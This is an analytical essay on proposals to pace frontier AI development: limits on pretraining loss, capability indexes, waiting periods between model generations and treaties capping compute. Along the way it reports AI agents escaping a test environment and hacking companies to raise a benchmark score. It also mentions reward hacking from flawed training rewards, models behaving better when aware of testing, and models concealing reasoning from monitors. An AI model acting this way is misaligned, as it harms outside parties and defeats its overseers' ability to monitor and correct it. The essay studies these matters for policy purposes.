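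Pachocki considers the proposal urgent because he thinks AI could transform pretraining research as early as 2027, as suddenly as it transformed mathematics. He also thinks work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to speed up enough to keep pace.

Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, and his figures do not point to an obvious limit. He admits that nobody could predict that these abilities would appear at these losses, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit of 0.70 would be a round number near the loss where danger is suspected to begin.

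How much such a limit would restrain OpenAI depends on whether its loss keeps falling at the recent rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November, according to 机器之心. At the recent rate, OpenAI would then reach 0.70 in two and a half months. At the old rate it would take almost a year and a half, and for most of that time the limit would have no effect.

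### Comparing companies

A common limit also requires a common test. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's own data, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code. Because these losses were measured on different data, they don't show that Claude Fable 5.2 is three times as good.

Even if two companies use the same text, they may divide it into tokens differently. Suppose one splits a 100-byte passage into 25 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.8 per token, while the other splits it into 20 tokens and its model has a loss of 1.0 per token. Both models have a total loss of 20, so they predict the passage equally well, although the second seems 25% worse when loss is measured per token. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, which gives both models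 the same score.

Microsoft could already compare itself with OpenAI because it uses the same tokens and has access to OpenAI's test data. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819, according to thezvi. Other companies would need a neutral test set. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could make one fairly easily. The choice of text would still matter, since a test made of code would favour companies that train heavily on code.

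Companies could instead limit how far each one's loss falls on its own test, but the same limit would restrict some companies more than others. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.012 between Fable 5.2 and its best internal model, while OpenAI's fell by 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and its internal model. A limit of 0.01 would allow Anthropic most of its last reduction again, but OpenAI only about a third.

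Percentages would not solve this, because part of the loss is unavoidable and nobody knows how large that part is. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.50, the same improvement removes less than a third. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence.

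### More capability at the same loss

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but one that misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, above all from reinforcement learning. To show how much this can be, he set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report the results:

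| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's test, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a high loss may be too.

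This is a strong argument against limiting loss alone. But Pachocki had already listed the same weakness and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two positions are closer than the headlines about their exchange suggest. It is still uncertain how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. These AI researchers could then probably build still smarter systems without breaking the limit.

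### Gaming the measure

The formula for loss makes it easy to score badly on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but Kaplan lists subtler ones, such as changing how training winds down or training partly for something other than predicting the next token. These can raise the loss without making the finished model worse.

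Customers do not pay for low training loss, so a company gives up nothing by raising it. Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to game, because a company could lower its score only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

A company near a limit might also lower its model's score by testing it with less reasoning time or fewer tools. According to 机器之心, Anthropic used different settings in its own comparison, testing its Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. An independent evaluator would have to control the settings and, for a limit on loss, also read the training code.

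### Which stage of training is riskier

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would make AI less safe. Companies would take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning, as navies turned to cruisers when a treaty limited battleships. Companies might even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage of training, where it would not count toward the limit.

Anthropic uses thousands of sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If one set has a badly designed reward, intensive training on it can teach the model to maximize the score instead of doing what its developer wanted. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to such faults.

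His evidence that stronger pretraining is safer comes from four Claude models that went through later training together. In automated checks for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, they scored as follows, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

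Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better. Data from four models, all from one company, is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, and IT之家 reports that he acknowledged Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning on request. He thinks stronger monitoring models can make up for it. The two companies disagree about what to limit partly because they disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous, and neither has published enough evidence to settle that.

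Kaplan would keep training loss as an early warning and add a capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside each company would check the results, including those for models that outsiders cannot use. This mix would be harder to get around than one number. But each measure would need its own limit, and negotiators would have to decide what happens when a model exceeds one limit but not the others.

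### How a capability index works

Epoch AI built the ECI because no single test covers the whole range of models. Old tests are too easy for new models, and new tests are too hard for old ones. The index links them with the equation

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. Psychologists use the same kind of equation to score intelligence tests.

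If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit more capable should score 73%, two units 88%, and three units 95%.

The index ranks models well. A model that does better on most tests gets a higher score, and small changes to the method rarely alter the broad ranking. But the size of a unit comes from the equation, as Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. The equation assumes that, on every test, going from 50% to 73% is the same improvement as going from 88% to 95%. Other curves can fit the results just as well and would space the models differently. The numbers are also a convention. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150.

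The ECI's data are also sparse. According to Lewis, a human ability test may draw on hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered. The ECI covers about 50 tests and 200 models, and most models have been run on only a minority of the tests.

### Half the pace

Lewis argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody can show that one point on the ECI, or a fall of 0.01 in loss, is the same increase in capability at every level. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, although someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.

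This is a serious problem for any agreement to develop AI at "half the pace". METR also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model can complete 50% of the time. Suppose the horizon is 10 hours and, without an agreement, would grow eightfold a year to reach 640 hours after two years. The ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the horizon, so halving the pace on the ECI would allow a horizon of 80 hours. Halving the growth in hours would allow 325. Both governments in such an agreement could truthfully say they had halved the pace, even if one allowed a horizon about four times as long as the other did.

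Either reading could be wrong. If hours measure capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from 293 to 719 minutes, was bigger than all earlier progress in AI, which Lewis finds absurd. But a straight line on the ECI may understate progress just as badly, if each further point changes what AI can do more than the last one did.

Measuring progress by training loss gives a third result, in which half of OpenAI's 2026 rate of improvement would still be about three and a half times its rate from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's capability scores sped up much less than its improvement in loss, so a company's progress could be accelerating sharply by one measure while staying at a constant rate by the other.

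Going back to an earlier pace would require knowing how much the pace has changed since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Restoring the old pace could therefore mean cutting the present one by anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

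The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR attributed most of it to AI doing AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's scores had a similar speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The index fits both explanations, but they call for different limits, because restricting AI's role in research would restore the old pace only if METR's explanation is correct.

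A fixed ceiling avoids much of this difficulty because it depends only on the order of the models. If someone stretched or squeezed the ECI and moved the ceiling with it, the same models would still lie above the ceiling. Pachocki's plan has this advantage because it sets no speed and lets developers move to the next limit when monitoring is good enough. They would still have to decide how far away to put the next limit, with little help from the scale.

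### Error ranges and saturated tests

A ceiling on capability scores would still need an alarm level that allows for error. Epoch AI's index puts o3 at 147.1, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5. o3 would probably exceed a limit of 146, but its developer could reasonably dispute that. If the limit were 148, o3 would be within it on Epoch AI's index but over it on Anthropic's version, where it scores 149.

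The range for o3 is 3.2 points wide. The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 3.2 points is nearly three months of progress. It may now be only about a month, because on Anthropic's version the company's unreleased models went from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November.

Errors grow when a test has too few questions that are hard for the models, because models with nearly perfect scores are difficult to rank. If the parameter a is 1, the ECI equation counts a rise from 97% to 99% as 1.1 units, the same as a rise from 50% to 75%. On a 100-question test, the rise from 97% to 99% is a difference of two answers, which a couple of badly written questions could produce.

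METR struggled to measure the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Its best estimate was 12 hours, but the range ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. If a treaty banned models with a horizon above 24 hours, this estimate could not establish whether Opus 4.6 was over the limit. By November, METR was reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

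Adding harder tests would help, but it can also distort the scale. Lewis suspects that part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 came from new reasoning tests, which happened to suit the new reasoning models and separated them more sharply than older tests would have. If a legal limit were based on the index, every developer would have a stake in the choice of tests. A developer whose models were unusually good at coding would want fewer coding tests, to keep its score down.

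High scores may also exaggerate what a model can do outside the tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from the ECI imply. If so, a limit on ECI scores could take effect well before models become dangerous. A limit on training loss could instead miss dangerous models, because reinforcement learning can make a model dangerous while its loss stays the same.

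### The case for using an imperfect measure

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections to limiting loss but still favour it. They examine a simple version, in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think AI is already dangerous enough to justify slowing down, so they do not need to know exactly which level of loss is dangerous.

Larsen and colleagues worry that, under the limit, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies could not fully use. If someone stole these methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could jump most of the way to the level it would have reached without the limit. They argue that the delay would still have given researchers more time for safety work, and that the jump might never happen if companies lifted the limit gradually. They would much prefer to limit research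 on better pretraining methods too.

Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst cases of gaming and improve the rules. An agreed standard, even a poor one, would give companies something to amend. It might also distract them from a better standard, though Larsen and colleagues think the benefit outweighs this risk. The argument depends on a trusted judge, and Pachocki's essay does not name one.

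Publishing the figures is useful even without a limit. Outsiders learned how sharply OpenAI's pretraining had accelerated only because the company released its training losses, and Anthropic released its own within two weeks. For this purpose the figures don't have to be comparable between companies, since a sudden fall in one company's loss is informative by itself.

Negotiators also wouldn't have to choose a number for a temporary freeze, just as they didn't for Hughes's 1921 proposal to stop building capital ships. But "no lower loss" could mean that each company stays at its own lowest loss, or that none goes below the lowest loss any company has reached. Microsoft's lowest loss, 0.819, is 0.087 above OpenAI's, a gap of nearly seven months at OpenAI's 2026 rate of progress. Microsoft would have to stay behind under the first rule, as Japan did, but could catch up under the second while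 OpenAI waited.

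## Waiting periods between generations of AI models

A waiting period restricts how soon a developer can use a new model to help build the next one. Unlike a limit on training loss or capability scores, it does not restrict how good a model can be. In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Days are far easier to measure than capability, but someone still has to decide which models the wait applies to and what work those models can do in the meantime.

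### From an open letter to a number of days

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). It asked for the means to slow down, so people could sign it without agreeing on when to slow down or by how much. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement, saying it expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

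*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down on 12 September. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other was an incident OpenAI had revealed a week earlier, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

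The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Hassabis added that the details needed working through. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the American and Chinese governments both rejected the call.

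On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. None of these layers limits how fast a company develops AI. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and it is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could discuss a limit at those meetings.

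### The November proposal

Amodei (2026) gave the first numbers on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law is aimed mainly at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei treats this as a matter of degree. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, with no human involved. Amodei thinks the second kind would be dangerous and may soon be possible, and he wants "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes". Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

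He suggests limiting progress with a delay of "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could be used to help improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the delay substantially. Safety work would be exempt.

Amodei also wants a limit based on capability, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. An agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. The essay gives no values for the thresholds, and choosing them would be harder than choosing a number of days. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher on a capability index and does slightly better on tests for misaligned behaviour. The agency would need a way to measure both changes and a rule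 for how much safety must improve for a given gain in capability.

The rest of the proposed law would support these limits. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the model, and outside evaluators would work inside each company.

As a smaller first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals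 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Diario TI, he describes all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### How much a wait slows development

Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce each generation of models, and a waiting period adds its full length to that time. The last column shows how much bigger each generation's improvement would have to be to cancel out the delay.

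| Wait | Days per generation | Generations per year | Reduction | Improvement that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 | | |
| 14 days | 134 | 2.7 | 10% | 1.12 times as large |
| 60 days | 180 | 2.0 | 33% | 1.5 times as large |
| 90 days | 210 | 1.7 | 43% | 1.75 times as large |

If each generation under the 60-day wait improves on the last by 1.5 times as much as before, capability grows exactly as fast as it did without the wait. Improvements could well get larger, because during the wait researchers can keep finding better methods and the company can keep installing chips, all of which can go into the next model. A rule about the time between models does not limit the size of each improvement, just as the Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers.

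The reductions in the table are also too large if research continues with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one does. During a 60-day wait, the company uses the old model to do work that would take 30 days with the new one. It then needs another 90 days with the new model, so the generation takes 150 days instead of 120, and the number of generations per year falls by 20%. The reduction is about 4% if the new model speeds up research by only 10%, and 31% if it speeds up research tenfold.

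The best argument for a waiting period is that it would slow progress only a little while AI is a minor help to researchers, but much more once AI does most of the research. If AI could build its successor in 10 days, a company could go through 36 generations in a year. With a 60-day wait before each model could start on the next, it could go through only five. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the rule is meant more to stop a runaway process than to slow the present one.

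Häggström, a critic of the plan, assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic could no longer stop Claude after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six legal waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days. That is roughly 12 to 18 months, within the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The calculation assumes that work stops during each wait and that the generations do not get bigger.

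The six-week delay happens only once, so it moves the schedule back by 42 days, as much as three 14-day waits, and leaves the pace after that unchanged. Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its effect on the frontier as a whole depends on Anthropic's lead. A six-week delay by Anthropic holds back the frontier by the full six weeks if a rival is three months behind, but by only a month if the rival is one month behind, because the rival then reaches the same point first.

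### Which models have to wait

The proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so it needs a threshold on a scale of capability and faces the same difficulties as capability indexes. If the threshold were a gain of 5 points, a developer could build five models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period would prevent this, because the second model in the series would be 8 points ahead. Even then, if scores are as uncertain as Epoch AI's score for o3, a measured gain of 5 points might really be 3 or 7.

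Anthropic's own rule covers models that advance the frontier, which could mean the company's frontier or the whole industry's. If it means the industry's, a company in second place could make a large improvement and use the new model immediately, as long as it did not overtake the leader. A law like this would let laggards catch up while the leader waited. If it means each company's own frontier, laggards would have to wait too, which would help preserve the leader's advantage. Companies would probably disagree about which definition to use, depending on their position in the race.

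The starting date also needs a definition. Developers train models in several stages and can use a model before the last stage ends. If the wait starts only when training ends, a developer could use the unfinished model for research beforehand. If it starts when the first usable version appears and the last stage takes 60 days, a 60-day wait would end just as training did and might not delay the developer at all.

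### What counts as safety work

The exemption for safety work makes sense because the wait is supposed to give people time to study the new model, and they cannot do that without using it. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that at Anthropic, safety work can begin as soon as the company approves a model for internal use.

The same work can improve both safety and capability. If a new model finds a badly designed reward in a set of practice tasks, fixing the reward makes the next model less likely to cheat and probably better at the tasks. A tool that searches training code for security holes may also find errors that slow training down. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker, so a great deal of ordinary programming would have to be classified as exempt or forbidden. The rule would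 also have to cover results, because capability researchers could immediately use a method that the new model discovered during a safety project, even if they never used the model.

Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much work as capability research than too little. Under a waiting period, this would mean delaying any project that serves both safety and capabilities. Some safety work would then start 60 or 90 days late, which would work against the aim of letting safety catch up.

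### Measuring a slowdown against an unseen schedule

It is hard for an outsider to know whether Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already stated in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, that it had chosen to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus cannot show, however, that the training run would otherwise have started on time. Historians have the same difficulty in judging whether the battleships cancelled by the Washington treaty would otherwise have been completed.

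Amodei's answer to doubts like these is embedded evaluators, whom he considers the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could read a company's plans before it changed them and see how it used its chips afterwards. Checking chip use matters because, as Business Today reports, Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If the company uses chips meant for pretraining to do reinforcement learning during the six weeks, its models may improve almost as fast as before.

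How much evaluators can see is uncertain. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in, but thinks neither company has given them the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. A company could also mislead evaluators by scheduling a training run earlier than it could start and then announcing a delay.

METR's study of Anthropic tried to measure the pace of AI progress from inside the company. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most informative evidence from the public version of the study.

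METR's estimate of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace is too imprecise to serve as a baseline. Suppose a 60-day wait cuts the pace by a third, and evaluators then find Anthropic advancing at 1.6 times the earlier pace. The company might have slowed from 2.4 times, or it might have been going at 1.6 times all along. The slowdown from the 14-day wait would be even harder to detect, since it is 10% at most.

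Anthropic's own figures do not fill this gap. By its count, Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This helps in judging how close the company is to full recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't measure how fast the work goes. The figure might not fall during a waiting period, because the previous model could keep leading the same projects. The compute figures Kaplan disclosed in December cover finished models and leave out experiments. Regular reports on how much computing power goes to capability research, safety and customers would reveal more, particularly if evaluators could check them against the machines' records.

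A waiting period is much easier to verify than a slowdown. An evaluator needs only the date when training ended and a log of the jobs the new model did over the following weeks, whereas nobody can verify a promise to go at half speed without knowing what full speed would have been. A company could still comply fully with a waiting period and hardly slow down, in which case the rule would be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Anthropic has also not yet made use of the fact that a waiting period is easier to check. Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches finds no promise there that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log.

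### Too weak, or too convenient

Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and offering to slow to 50. After reading the second, he decided that the offer was really to slow to 85. He wants the car to stop, and thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should do all it can to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

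Häggström is right that 14 days is very little, and Amodei admits that it is much less than he wants the law to require. But a longer wait by Anthropic alone would delay progress by less than its full length. Six waits of 60 days come to almost a year, and Anthropic's lead over its American rivals is a few months at most, so another company would reach the same capabilities long before the year was up. A developer that takes a small first step also loses little if nobody follows, as in the earlier example of slowing from a speed of 2 to 1.9, but the step builds trust only if rivals match it. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a call for limits on superintelligence, but Tech Trenches notes that it included no threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

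Amodei rejects a full pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Their participation would remove the first objection and leave the other two in dispute.

Other critics suspect that the plan would mainly protect Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let incumbents set the terms and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He adds that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The charge of protecting Anthropic is weakened by the exemption for small companies, and a waiting period would most restrict whichever company is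 ahead. But a challenger close to the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators as Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion on the stock market.

Anthropic's lobbying better supports the critics' case. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than the federal government in most areas. The waiting period does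 not yet have a bill or a sponsor.

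## Proposed treaties to cap or halt AI development

Critics who find a waiting period too weak often want governments to ban superintelligence altogether. Governments would still have to choose where to draw the line, even though zero is an obvious focal point. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a ban has to stop the research and training that lead towards it, and these differ only by degree from ordinary AI development. Governments still argue over which small experiments a zero limit on nuclear tests allows, and they would have more to argue about under a ban on superintelligence.

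### A ban made of numbers

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, published another draft treaty. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes its articles and the reasons for them.

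The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft treats anyone who breaks its numerical limits without permission as trying to build one. In practice, the ban consists of these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
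| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could not break the main ban quickly.

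The main limit is a tenth of the European threshold for training compute and a hundredth of the American ones. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. Countries could keep using these models but could not train new ones on that scale.

Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also expect better methods to make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. They would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They cite the Washington treaty, which made navies scrap ships they already had, as a precedent for a limit below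 current practice.

Such an agreement would be deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, but its numerical limit is open to dispute. Scher and colleagues call that limit a starting point. A government that accepted all their reasons but wanted a smaller safety margin could propose a higher limit of 10^25.

The number would also be hard to change. The United States and China would each have a veto on the treaty's executive council. The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the two governments deadlocked, the old number would stay in place and allow more capable models as methods improved.

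Finally, someone has to decide when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues think it may need to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they face, but they leave the exact conditions open.

### Defining superintelligence in law

Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

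Sanders and Casar have published two definitions of superintelligence for their bill to ban it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both definitions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

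A ban on AIs that "match or exceed" human performance might cover models that people already use, since today's best models match humans at a broad range of tasks. A ban only on AIs that exceed human performance in most domains would be narrower, but it leaves open which humans to compare them with. Suppose a court looks at 20 domains and finds that a model beats the average adult in 15 of them and leading experts in 6. The ban would apply to the model if the court compares it with the average adult, but not if it compares it with leading experts.

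Casar said the bill would also immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. AI already does part of this work, so the law would need to specify how much is too much. The pause on advanced AI needs a threshold too, and the new department could not set it in time because the pause would begin before the department was running.

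### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland and colleagues' essay on pacing, wants to slow AI for much longer than Amodei does, but it does not want to stop it. In July 2026 it released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States makes the choices the group recommends. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the scenario, the United States and China in this scenario put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. They then agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment before going further.

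Plan A also gives reasons not to go too slowly. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties often have. A country might have hidden some of its chips, and the project estimates that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and methods would also eventually let small laboratories train dangerous models. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

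Negotiators can estimate from these risks roughly how long they have, which is more guidance than MIRI's draft offers. But the two countries would still have to choose a way to measure capability and decide how fast to raise the limit. A government that suspected the other of hiding many chips would want to raise it faster, while one more worried about misaligned AI would want to raise it more slowly.

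For the United States alone, Lifland and colleagues suggest four options, each with an example of a number:

| Option | Example | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | When training can resume |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How large the shares should be |
| Older models only | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | What counts as AI research |
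| Maximum risk | Each company may create a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | How large the risk is |

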